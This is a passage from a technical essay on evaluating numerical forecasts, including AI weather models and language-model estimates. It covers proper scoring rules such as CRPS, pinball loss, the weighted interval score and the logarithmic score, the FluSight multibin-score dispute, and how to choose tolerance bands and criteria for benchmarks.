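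A forecaster can gain from this kind of selection without predicting too many extremes, so the comparison with the extremist can apply to HRES even though it forecasts about as many cold and wind records as occur. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, multiplying the perfect forecast by 1.73 makes it vary as much as the outcomes, so it passes any cut-off exactly as often as they do. Its squared error on the highest 5% of outcomes falls from 2.12 to about 1.45, while its error over all cases rises from 0.67 to 0.85. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of what might happen, so its forecasts vary less than the weather. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, with its full variation.

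When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES again performed best. They then used a *threshold-weighted* squared error, which covers all cases but counts only the part of each error that lies beyond the record. By this measure, at longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models and Aurora was generally the best.

This score has its own bias, because it penalises false alarms more than misses of the same size. Suppose the record is 40°C. If the forecast is 38°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is 42°C and the temperature reaches 38°C, the penalty is 12. False alarms made up between 65% and 86% of HRES's total penalty. The score also favours forecasts of the mean, which the AI models learn to produce. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that the score may not suit users for whom missing a disaster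 is worse than a false alarm.

So they also separated each model's calibration from its information, by adjusting the forecasts to fit the outcomes and measuring how good the adjusted forecasts were. Except for Pangu-Weather, which was weaker, the models had roughly the same amount of information about records and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a similar adjustment at a range of cut-offs, up to record-breaking values. AI models were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed from one cut-off to another. Much of the sensitivity to the evaluator's choices therefore seems to come from calibration.

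Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran their own checks. One kept only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still had the smaller errors. This avoids selecting cases by outcome, but it drops those where HRES alone raised a false alarm. By the 2022 counts, at most 30 of HRES's 99 false alarms for heat could also have been false alarms by GraphCast.

Their precision-recall curves are better evidence. The researchers shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts and recorded what share of the forecast records occurred (precision) and what share of the actual records were forecast (recall). Precision accounts for false alarms, and the shifts let a cautious model forecast more records. HRES had higher precision at any given recall, which suggests that its forecasts contained better information about when records would be broken. Biegert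 and colleagues found no such clear lead, but they studied a different year and a partly different set of models, and their measure also accounts for how far a value goes beyond the record. The question remains open for models that output a single number.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an observation exceeded the record, and took this as a sign that the models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Some of that growth would appear even in a perfect forecast. In the simulation, the perfect forecast falls short by two thirds of the outcome on average, so the shortfall grows linearly with the outcome. The effect should be much weaker for real weather two days ahead, because luck plays a smaller part, so it may not explain the whole pattern.

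Newer AI models give probabilities for a range of outcomes, which removes the mismatch between forecasting an average and forecasting one possible course. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found instead that the AI models clearly beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) on record-breaking heat, in all regions and at all lead times considered. The AI models were better calibrated in the tail and missed fewer records, and weather-station data confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that such models lead for most of the variables and lead times it examined, even beyond local historical records.

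## Scores for whole distributions, which need no band

A forecaster that gives a probability for every range of values also gives the probability that the outcome falls below each cut-off, and an evaluator can score all those probabilities together. Pinball loss and the weighted interval score evaluate a list of quantiles, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the logarithmic score evaluate a full distribution. All four are proper and none needs a tolerance band, but they can rank the same forecasters differently.

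### Pinball loss and the weighted interval score

Suppose a forecaster reports *q* as its *τ*-quantile (*τ* is 0.25 for the 25% quantile). In the form that Bosse (2025), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, gives, the pinball loss is

$$\mathrm{QS}_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}2(1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q,\\ 2\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q.\end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better. (Many authors leave out the factor of 2.) As with the interval score, a forecaster does best by reporting its real quantile, because at that point raising *q* a little increases the expected penalty from outcomes below *q* as much as it reduces the expected penalty from outcomes above *q*.

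These are the losses for the five quantiles of the silver deficit from the first section, with a true value of 117.6 million ounces.

| Quantile | Forecast | Distance from the truth | Cost per unit | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 35.6 too low | 0.1 | 3.56 |
| 25% | 96 | 21.6 too low | 0.5 | 10.80 |
| 50% | 105 | 12.6 too low | 1 | 12.60 |
| 75% | 116 | 1.6 too low | 1.5 | 2.40 |
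| 95% | 135 | 17.4 too high | 0.1 | 1.74 |

The *weighted interval score* (WIS) is the average of these losses, here 6.22. It has its name because the same number comes from the interval score. With a median *m* and *K* intervals at nominal levels 1 − *α*ₖ, whose interval scores are *S*ₖ,

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,S_k\right).$$

The interval score is 53 for the 90% interval from 82 to 135 and 26.4 for the 50% interval from 96 to 116, and the overall score is again 6.22. This version also splits the overall score into about 3.06 for the width of the intervals and 3.16 for the forecast being too low.

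The weight *α*/2 cancels the penalty of 2/*α* in the interval score, so a unit of distance outside the 99% interval adds no more to the WIS than a unit outside the 50% interval. The WIS therefore penalizes huge misses much less than a 90% interval score alone. On QuantSightBench, an interval that is too low by a factor of 1,000 adds 138 to the log interval score. If all the quantiles were too low by that factor, the WIS on the same scale would be about 7.

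### CRPS as a sum of Brier scores

With *F*(*x*) again standing for the forecast probability of a value at or below *x*, the CRPS is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1(x\ge y)\bigr)^2dx,$$

where **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 if the true value *y* turned out to be at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be at or below *x*?", and the integral adds it up over every possible *x*.

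Suppose a forecaster thinks the silver deficit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 130 million ounces.

| Cut-off | Probability of being at or below it | Was it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 100 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 110 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 120 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

Multiplying each Brier score by the 10 units between cut-offs and adding the results gives 6.0. With a cut-off at every whole number the sum is 7.29, and with every possible cut-off it is 7.34, which is the CRPS. The same forecast would have looked excellent if scored only at the 120 cut-off and poor if scored only at 110.

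If a forecaster reports a single number, *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at that number. The Brier score is then 1 at every cut-off between the forecast and the truth and 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS is the distance between them. A point forecast of 105 scores 12.6. An evaluator can therefore compare point forecasts with distributions on one scale, in the original units. The WIS approximates the CRPS and approaches it as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows.

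### A histogram in place of a hit rate

A single CRPS mixes calibration with accuracy. To check calibration alone, an evaluator can use the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the value of *F* at the truth. In the silver example, *F*(117.6) is 0.752, so the truth fell about three quarters of the way up the forecast distribution. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

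The table shows what share of outcomes would fall in each quarter of the forecast distribution for four forecasters, assuming bell curves throughout.

| Forecaster | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| States half the true spread | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| States double the true spread | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Half a standard deviation too high | 43% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

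A U-shaped histogram means the forecasts are overconfident, a hump-shaped one means they are underconfident, and a sloped one means they tend to be too high or too low. An ECE calculated with a tolerance band can't distinguish overconfidence from this kind of bias.

A flat histogram is still weak evidence of a good forecaster. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution every day gets a flat histogram without knowing anything about the particular day. The forecaster in the last section with opposite errors on odd and even days would get one too, because the histogram pools the days. As with the ECE, the result also depends on the number of bins.

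### The logarithmic score and the confident miss

The *logarithmic score* is

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\ln f(y),$$

where *f* is the forecast's probability density. It uses only the density at the value that occurred and ignores how the forecaster distributed the rest. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves that it is essentially the only proper score with this property (when there are more than two possible outcomes).

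CRPS and the logarithmic score differ most on a forecast that is confident and wrong. The forecasts below are bell curves centred on 105, and the true value is 117.6.

| Stated standard deviation | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 80.3 |
| 0 (a point forecast) | 12.6 | Infinite |

However confident the forecaster was, its CRPS can't exceed 12.6, the score for a point forecast. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and for a bell curve it grows with the square of the miss, measured in standard deviations. A single score of 80.3 among a hundred forecasts adds 0.8 to the average, which can outweigh the other 99 combined.

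This difference can reverse a ranking even without a very large error. Suppose the centre of each forecast is as good as possible but the stated spread is wrong. The table shows the expected scores, with the true standard deviation as the unit.

| Stated spread | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| Correct | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| Double the true spread | 0.656 | 1.74 |

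The overconfident forecaster scores better than the underconfident one on CRPS but worse on the logarithmic score. Its 90% intervals contain the truth 59% of the time, yet its CRPS is only 8% worse than a calibrated forecaster's. If its intervals needed widening by a factor of 1.4, as GPT-5.4's did on QuantSightBench, its CRPS would be about 2% worse. A good CRPS is therefore poor evidence of calibration, and evaluators who use it should also report coverage or a PIT histogram.

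A large advantage of the logarithmic score is that the unit of measurement doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters. If an evaluator switches from ounces to the logarithm of ounces, every forecaster's density at the true value, *y* ounces, is multiplied by *y*, so every score shifts by ln *y* and the differences between forecasters stay the same.

Metaculus uses this score for numerical questions. It compares the logarithm of the forecast's density at the outcome with that of a baseline or other forecasters, and multiplies the difference by a constant. The 13-point difference between an 80% and a 70% forecast on a yes-or-no question comes from the same rule, since 100 × ln(0.8/0.7) is 13.4. On a numerical question, a forecaster whose density at the outcome is twice a rival's outscores the rival by the same number of points whether the question is about dollars or degrees. The score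 is noisy because it depends on the density at a single point, which few people or models can estimate precisely.

### The FluSight dispute

A distribution score can include a tolerance band too. FluSight is an influenza forecasting contest that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since the 2013/14 season. Teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits involving flu-like symptoms, both one to four weeks ahead and at the season's peak. They also forecast the weeks in which the season starts and peaks. For each forecast, they divide their probability among bins, which are 0.1 percentage points wide for percentages and one week wide for timing.

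The contest used a logarithmic score, but counted the probability in neighbouring bins as well as in the correct one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability in bin *i* and *y* is the correct bin, this *multibin* score is

$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=-d}^{d}p_{y+i}\right).$$

This score has no minus sign, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives an example from an early version with *d* = 1. A team assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to weeks 44, 45 and 46, the season starts in week 45, and the team scores ln(0.6) = −0.51. In 2015–16, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the band was one bin on either side for every target. The contest later widened it to five bins for the percentages, so that probability placed within 0.5 percentage points of the true value earned credit, and kept it at one week for the timing.

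The band had a practical purpose, because the difference between 2.3% and 2.4% of visits matters little to a health official planning hospital staff, and the CDC revises the percentages after first publishing them. Reich, Brooks and colleagues used the score to compare 22 models over seven seasons in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (2019). They averaged the logarithms and took the exponential so that readers could interpret the result as an average probability. In the most predictable region, the better models averaged 0.54 for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

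Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed that the score is improper, meaning that a team can expect to do better by reporting something other than its belief. The proof rewrites the multibin score as an ordinary logarithmic score. Take a forecast and blur it, replacing the probability in each bin by the average over that bin and its *d* neighbours on either side. Call the blurred probabilities *p̃*. Then

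$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=-d}^{d}p_{y+i}\right)=\ln\tilde p_y+\ln(2d+1).$$

The last term is a constant, so the contest was in effect blurring every forecast and then applying a proper score. A team did best if its blurred forecast matched its belief, so it had to submit a forecast sharper than that belief. Three of Bracher's examples, all for the peak week with *d* = 1, show how strange the best submission can be.

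| Belief | Best submission | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely | Week 4 for certain | −0.270 | 0 |
| Week 4: 1/3; weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6: 1/6 each | Weeks 3 and 5: 50% each | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%; week 5: 9% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the middle row, the team should give a probability of zero to the most likely week. In the last row, it should give a probability of zero to a week that it thinks has a 60% chance.

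Bracher measured the effect on real forecasts by making this change to the national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The last two columns give the published scores as average probabilities.

| Target | Original score | Altered score | Original probability | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
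| 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Gains of 3% to 12% in average probability could easily reorder teams with similar scores, but they are small compared with the differences between good and bad models. On the three seasonal targets, for example, Reich and colleagues' best single model scored 0.36 and a historical average scored 0.14. The test covers only one team in one season, but the altered forecasts contained no new information about influenza. The altered forecasts of percentages were rows of separate spikes, which Bracher thinks public health experts could hardly use.

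Bracher strongly doubts that anyone gamed the contest on purpose, but a team could do it by accident if it tuned its model to get the best multibin score on past seasons. At least one group of forecasters avoided this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* used the ordinary logarithmic score to choose the weights of its combined model, partly because that score is proper.

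Reich and several co-authors replied to Bracher's original letter, defending the score as easier for public health users to interpret. They had already acknowledged in the seven-season study that it was improper. Their defence has some force, since an official can understand "a 54% chance of being about right" more easily than an average logarithm. But the 54% depends on the band as much as on the models. It is the total probability the models assigned to eleven bins, and if it had been spread evenly, the bin containing the true value would have had about 5%.

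Centring the band on the outcome also causes trouble. The bands around neighbouring outcomes overlap, so the probability a forecast puts on one value can count towards its score under up to eleven different outcomes. If the organisers had instead fixed non-overlapping bins one percentage point wide in advance, the logarithmic score would have remained proper and a health official could still have read it as a probability. With fixed bins, however, a forecast just across a boundary from the truth gets no credit. Bracher prefers to rank teams by a proper score and report more readable measures beside it.

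*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports that the CDC's contest counted only the correct bin from the 2019–20 season on, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* credits the exchange of letters for the change. The organisers also replaced any score below −10 with −10, to keep one miss from ruining a team's average. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that this makes the score improper too, but the distortion is tiny. A team gains by cutting a bin's probability to zero only if it believes that probability is below about *e*⁻⁹, or 0.012%.

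By 2023–24 the contest had moved to quantile forecasts. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* ranks models by their weighted interval score (WIS) relative to a baseline and reports coverage separately. The models with the highest coverage often, but not always, had the best WIS.

### Raw units or logarithms

CRPS gives every cut-off the same weight per unit, so questions with large answers dominate an average. For example, if two forecasters give point forecasts of weekly infections in two countries, the country with more infections dominates each forecaster's average score.

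| | Large country, truth 100,000 | Small country, truth 100 | Average CRPS | Average CRPS on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 110,000 | 300 | 5,100 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster B | 120,000 | 110 | 10,005 | 0.14 |

A wins easily in raw units although its forecast for the small country was three times too high. B wins if the evaluator takes the logarithm of forecasts and outcomes before scoring. On that scale the CRPS of a point forecast is the log-ratio error. For a full distribution, the log-scale CRPS is

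$$\int_0^\infty \bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1(x\ge y)\bigr)^2\,\frac{dx}{x},$$

which is the same sum of Brier scores with a weight of 1/*x* on each cut-off. The cut-offs between 100 and 200 then carry as much weight in total as those between 10,000 and 20,000. So CRPS doesn't favour any single cut-off, but the choice of scale still decides how much each range of cut-offs counts.

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for scoring epidemic forecasts on a log scale because infections grow by multiplication. If cases double from 1,000 to 2,000, a forecaster who expected no growth is off by 1,000 and one who expected two doublings is off by 2,000. Both misjudged the growth rate by the same amount, so they get the same penalty on the log scale.

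They tested the effect on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths as 23 quantiles. The data covered seven models and 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored the forecasts with the WIS, first in raw units and then after adding 1 and taking logarithms. In raw units, the score rose almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. Their regression for cases two weeks ahead implies that a forecast with a median of 100,000 typically scored about 3,200 times as high as one with a median of 10. On the log scale, the smaller forecast scored about twice as high as the larger one, and a higher score is worse.

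For a single forecast, the models mostly kept their order when the scale changed. The averages over many forecasts changed considerably, and more so at longer horizons. The Hub's combined forecast stayed first under both scales, for cases and for deaths. Two models moved most in the comparison for cases:

- A model called ILM-EKF improved on the log scale. It tended to overshoot, which is expensive in raw units when case numbers are high.
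- The Hub's own baseline got worse. Its intervals often reached down to zero, which makes them extremely wide on a log scale.

The scale also affects which mistakes are penalised most heavily. In raw units, models receive the largest penalties when they predict further growth after an epidemic has peaked. Logarithms increase the relative penalty for missing the start of an upswing while numbers are still low. A health ministry might prefer raw units if it worries about full hospitals, or logarithms if it wants early warning.

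Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, along with a few forecasts (under 0.2% for each model) that were wildly wrong and would have dominated the averages. They say that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts, so their results come from cleaner data than most evaluators will have. The results also depend on the number added before taking logarithms, since adding 0.001 instead of 1 gave the smallest countries the most weight.

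An evaluator has to transform the forecasts and outcomes *before* scoring, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterwards makes the score improper. In one simulation, a forecaster whose true log standard deviation was 1 got the best score by reporting 0.9. Dividing the CRPS by the true value, to get a "percentage CRPS", is generally improper too. It weights each outcome by 1/*y*, as MAPE does, so for the wide lognormal belief used earlier, the best distribution to report would again have its median at 0.37*m*. Dividing by the last value known when the forecast was made keeps the score proper, because that value doesn't depend on the outcome.

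### OpenEstimate

Language models can state whole distributions when asked. In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues asked six models, all now outdated, to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers made these statistics by filtering public datasets with random conditions, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The set has 43 statistics on jobs from Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from PitchBook and 74 on health from NHANES, a US survey. The models stated each belief as a Bayesian prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing data. For each prior, the models chose a bell curve, a lognormal or a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions) and gave its two parameters.

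Renda and colleagues compared each prior with what a statistician would conclude from five random records and no prior knowledge. The table shows the ratio of the model's CRPS to that baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the model did better.

| Model | Health (NHANES) | Jobs (Glassdoor) | Finance (PitchBook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 2.50 | 1.04 |
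| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 3.31 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.76 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.17 | 10.56 | 2.74 |

Only one of the eighteen figures is below 1, and only slightly. The paper also measured accuracy by the absolute error of each prior's mean, again relative to the baseline. Most models did no better than five records on that measure. Yet o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. On health, o4-mini was usually closer but still had a worse average CRPS than the baseline. Large misses or overly narrow priors could explain this.

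The priors from o4-mini were still useful. When Renda and colleagues combined them with the five records, the result beat the records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

Two features of the scoring make the ratios hard to interpret. In the formula as printed, the baseline's CRPS is averaged over all the statistics in a dataset before the division, so a cholesterol level near 200 counts far more than a proportion between 0 and 1. Log-transforming the positive quantities, or dividing statistic by statistic, would have evened this out. The accuracy measure also scores the mean of the forecast by absolute error, which rewards reporting the median, so a model with a sensible but skewed forecast scores worse than it should.

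Renda and colleagues present CRPS as their measure of calibration, though it also reflects accuracy. Their four-bin PIT histogram is better evidence on calibration. It counts how often the truth fell in each quarter of the prior's probability. For every model and domain, the lowest quarter held more than 25% of the true values, so the models tended to overestimate. In some cases the highest quarter also held more than 25%, giving the histogram the U shape that indicates overconfidence. The job data contain 43 statistics, so the share in a quarter has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, and only large departures from 25% are informative.

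### Predicting the quality of an answer

CRPS also helps when the uncertain quantity is the quality of a text. A model's 80% confidence in a summary could mean an 80% chance that the summary is fully correct, or certainty that it is 80% correct. Researchers have often avoided this ambiguity by applying an arbitrary cut-off to a quality score.

In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) instead predict the quality score itself, with a 95% interval. Their benchmark covers eleven tasks, including summarisation, translation and writing code, and uses a continuous measure suited to each. One method collects signals such as the model's stated confidence and the agreement among repeated answers, then fits an ordinary regression from those signals to past quality scores. The regression gives a full distribution for each new answer,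 which can be scored with CRPS without a threshold. The other method asks a language model for the score and interval directly.

The regression predicted scores with low CRPS after as few as 16 labelled examples, while the language model's direct predictions were inconsistent. However, a low CRPS should be compared with a baseline. If the quality scores on some task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a forecaster who gives that same curve for every answer gets an average CRPS of 0.028 without reading any of the answers.

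### What a full distribution costs

Nobody seems to have published the cost of getting a full distribution from a language model rather than a single number. Papers in this literature rarely report costs of any kind. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of twelve benchmark papers in which none of the eight about agents reported running costs.

The compute needed to get a distribution from an agent must depend mainly on the method. Writing five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation, takes a few dozen extra tokens, when the agent may already have used many thousands on its research. Running the agent 20 times and treating the answers as a sample takes 20 times as much compute as a single run. It also measures how much the answers vary from run to run, which can be far less than the model's actual uncertainty.

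The simpler methods lose some information. A bell curve can't represent a belief that a company's revenue will either double or stay flat, depending on one contract. A list of quantiles can represent it roughly, but doesn't show the distribution's shape beyond the outermost quantiles. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) developed the WIS for COVID-19 forecasts that teams gave, for practical reasons, as intervals at several levels.

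To compute a logarithmic score from quantiles, an evaluator has to assume how the probability is distributed in the tails. In the silver example, the forecaster left 5% of its probability above 135 million ounces. If the deficit had been 140 million, the logarithmic score would be 5.7 with that 5% spread evenly up to 150 million, and 8.0 with it spread evenly up to 285 million. The WIS would be the same in both cases because it uses only the quantiles the forecaster supplied.

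## Choosing a criterion for a given purpose

Evaluators score numerical answers to test recall of facts, support a decision, rank systems or train them. An error has different consequences in each case, so the best criterion also differs.

### Answers that already have a value

Some numerical questions ask for a quantity that somebody has already counted or measured, such as how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The tolerance band for such a question should be just wide enough to allow for rounding, measurement error and later revisions.

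*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 factual questions for models to answer from memory. The original SimpleQA grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but *SimpleQA Verified* includes an accepted range in the reference answers. In general, counts up to 50 need an exact match, quantities from 51 to 10,000 get about ±1%, and larger ones get about ±5%. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%, a gain of about 20 questions. A percentage range applied to 96 questions. If the whole gain came from them, accuracy on those questions rose by about 20 percentage points, and any measured overconfidence on them fell by the same amount.

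Some of these ranges match a real source of disagreement. The reference answer for one Indian chief justice's tenure is 1 year and 161 days, and the range allows a day either way. Counting both the first and the last day gives 1 year and 162 days, so a model that gives this answer has the facts right.

Other ranges are harder to defend. The reference length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and the grader accepts 103 to 107, so it gives full marks to an answer claiming that the organisers shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. Tying the width to the size of the number also makes the allowed error jump at 10,000, from about 99 for a true value of 9,900 to about 505 for one of 10,100, although counting is no different above that point.

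A better width comes from the noise itself. If the reference has an error with standard deviation *σ*₁, and another reliable source has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*₂, a band of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

accepts about 95% of answers taken from that source, assuming bell curves. Haas and colleagues had already compared several sources for each numerical question and dropped questions where they disagreed by more than 5%. The same comparison could have set the widths.

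*SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, follows this principle, as ReplicationBench does with its author-set tolerances. It allows an error of 50 on a count of 1,374,915 cells, or 0.004%, because reasonable programs may filter the cells in different orders. The scoring code of *NuclearQAv2* (2026) applies a flat 15% to every question. Because the code divides by the true value and skips any answer that causes an error, a model gets no credit for correctly answering zero. Benchmarks also differ on rounding. The grading prompt of *DailyReport* (2026) treats 100 and 100.1 as the same number, but that of *Pix2Fact* (2026) treats 73% and 73.4% as different.

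Official statistics are also noisy because they get revised. Suppose the revisions between the first and final estimates of annual growth have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points (an invented number). A model that answers 2.1% when the database now shows 2.4% may have recalled the first release correctly, and a band of ±0.6 points would accept most such answers. The evaluator can instead remove the problem by asking for the figure "as first published".

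Noise-based bands don't suit forecasts, since even a good forecast of next year's growth may miss by a full point.

### Deriving the criterion from the cost of an error

Suppose an operator uses GPT-6 Astra's runtime forecasts to decide how long to reserve a machine. In the AgentTime tests, these forecasts were typically 1.4 times the actual runtime, and the typical error in either direction was a factor of 2.9. If the log errors follow the same bell curve whatever the forecast, their standard deviation is about 1.3. A forecast of 15 minutes then implies a median runtime of 10.7 minutes, with a long tail of longer runtimes.

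Say an unused minute costs 1 and a minute of overrun costs 9, because other jobs have to wait. Write *F*(*D*) for the probability that the task finishes by the deadline *D*. Moving the deadline back by a minute costs 1 with probability *F*(*D*) and saves 9 with probability 1 − *F*(*D*). The two balance when

$$F(D)=\frac{c_{\text{overrun}}}{c_{\text{overrun}}+c_{\text{unused}}}=\frac{9}{10},$$

so the operator should use the 90% quantile.

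| Deadline | Minutes | Chance of an overrun | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.7 | 50% | 157 |
| Astra's own forecast | 15 | 40% | 143 |
| Mean | 25 | 26% | 121 |
| 90% quantile | 57 | 10% | 102 |

Scoring runtime forecasts with a factor-of-2 band would reward agents for forecasting the median, which costs this operator about 55% more than the 90% quantile. A one-sided rule that counted any on-time run as a success would reward arbitrarily long deadlines. Pinball loss at the 90% quantile is proportional to the operator's cost, so it ranks agents by how much their errors cost. The evaluator can check calibration by testing whether nine in ten runs finish on time.

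Under a hard deadline, the system kills any unfinished run, so the length of the overrun doesn't matter. Suppose each reserved minute carries a penalty of 1, used or not, and losing a run carries a penalty of 300. The best deadline is then the point in the upper tail where the forecast's probability density falls to 1/300 per minute. For Astra's wide belief, this is 48 minutes, the 87% quantile. A forecaster with the same median but a log standard deviation of 0.5 should choose 30 minutes, the 98% quantile of that forecast. No single quantile is right for both, so the operator needs the whole distribution to set the deadline.

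A tolerance band is the right criterion when the consequences of an error depend only on whether it exceeds a threshold. A machined part either fits its housing or doesn't, and a contract may set a fixed penalty for any estimate that is off by more than 10%.

Forecasts can be useful for a decision even when their calibration score is poor. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models how much faster a new program for a graphics chip would run than a reference program. The models spread their probability over eight bins, each generally about a factor of 1.4 wide. A developer can use these forecasts to choose which programs to test on real hardware. Testing only the programs that Gemini-3 Flash ranked highest would give the developer 93% of the best available speedup, averaged over several testing budgets, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-V4. But ECE ranked the four models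 tested in the reverse order, with Gemini worst (0.62) and DeepSeek best (0.40). The ECE counted a forecast as right only if its most likely bin contained the actual speedup, whereas the developer only needs fast programs to rank above slow ones.

### What a hit-or-miss mark loses when systems are compared

Marking forecasts right or wrong throws away the size of each error, so an evaluator needs more questions to tell two systems apart. A classical result shows how many more in a simple case. Take *n* measurements from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation *σ*. Their average estimates the mean with a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Now suppose we record only whether each measurement is above a cut-off at the median. The share above it has a variance of 1/(4*n*), and a small shift in the mean changes that share by 1/(*σ*√(2π)) times the shift. Dividing the variance by the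 square of this slope gives

$$\frac{1/(4n)}{1/(2\pi\sigma^2)}=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A split at the median keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the efficiency of the original measurements, so we need about 1,570 binary marks to match the precision of 1,000 measurements. A cut-off at the 90th percentile keeps only 34%, so we need almost 3,000 marks.

The 64% doesn't apply directly to a tolerance band, which cuts on both sides of the truth. For an unbiased forecaster whose log errors have standard deviation *s*, the hit rate *h* within a factor of *k* contains this share of the information about *s*:

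$$\frac{2a^2\varphi(a)^2}{h(1-h)},\qquad a=\frac{\ln k}{s},$$

where *φ* is the bell-curve density. With *s* = 0.5 as before:

| Band | Hit rate | Information kept | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.05 | 8% | 4% | 24 times as many |
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 15% | 9% | 12 times |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 34% | 23% | 4.3 times |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 58% | 45% | 2.2 times |
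| Within a factor of 2 | 83% | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Within a factor of 3 | 97% | 45% | 2.2 times |

The best width gives a hit rate of about 86%. With a few hundred questions, a narrow band can hardly distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one, even though it looks rigorous.

These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, and with long-tailed errors the advantage can reverse. For a double-exponential distribution, the split at the median estimates the centre twice as efficiently as the average does. If a model occasionally confuses thousands with millions, a hit rate may well be steadier than a mean error. The loss also differs when two systems answer the same questions, because the comparison cancels some of the variation in difficulty. There is no loss for events such as a bill passing, because the outcome is already yes or no.

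Coverage, too, counts only whether each interval contains the true value, so it can suggest a large difference between models when a proper score shows almost none. Qin and Andriushchenko measured coverage of 77.1% for GPT-5.1 and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, both at low reasoning effort, but the models' log interval scores were 7.43 and 7.45.

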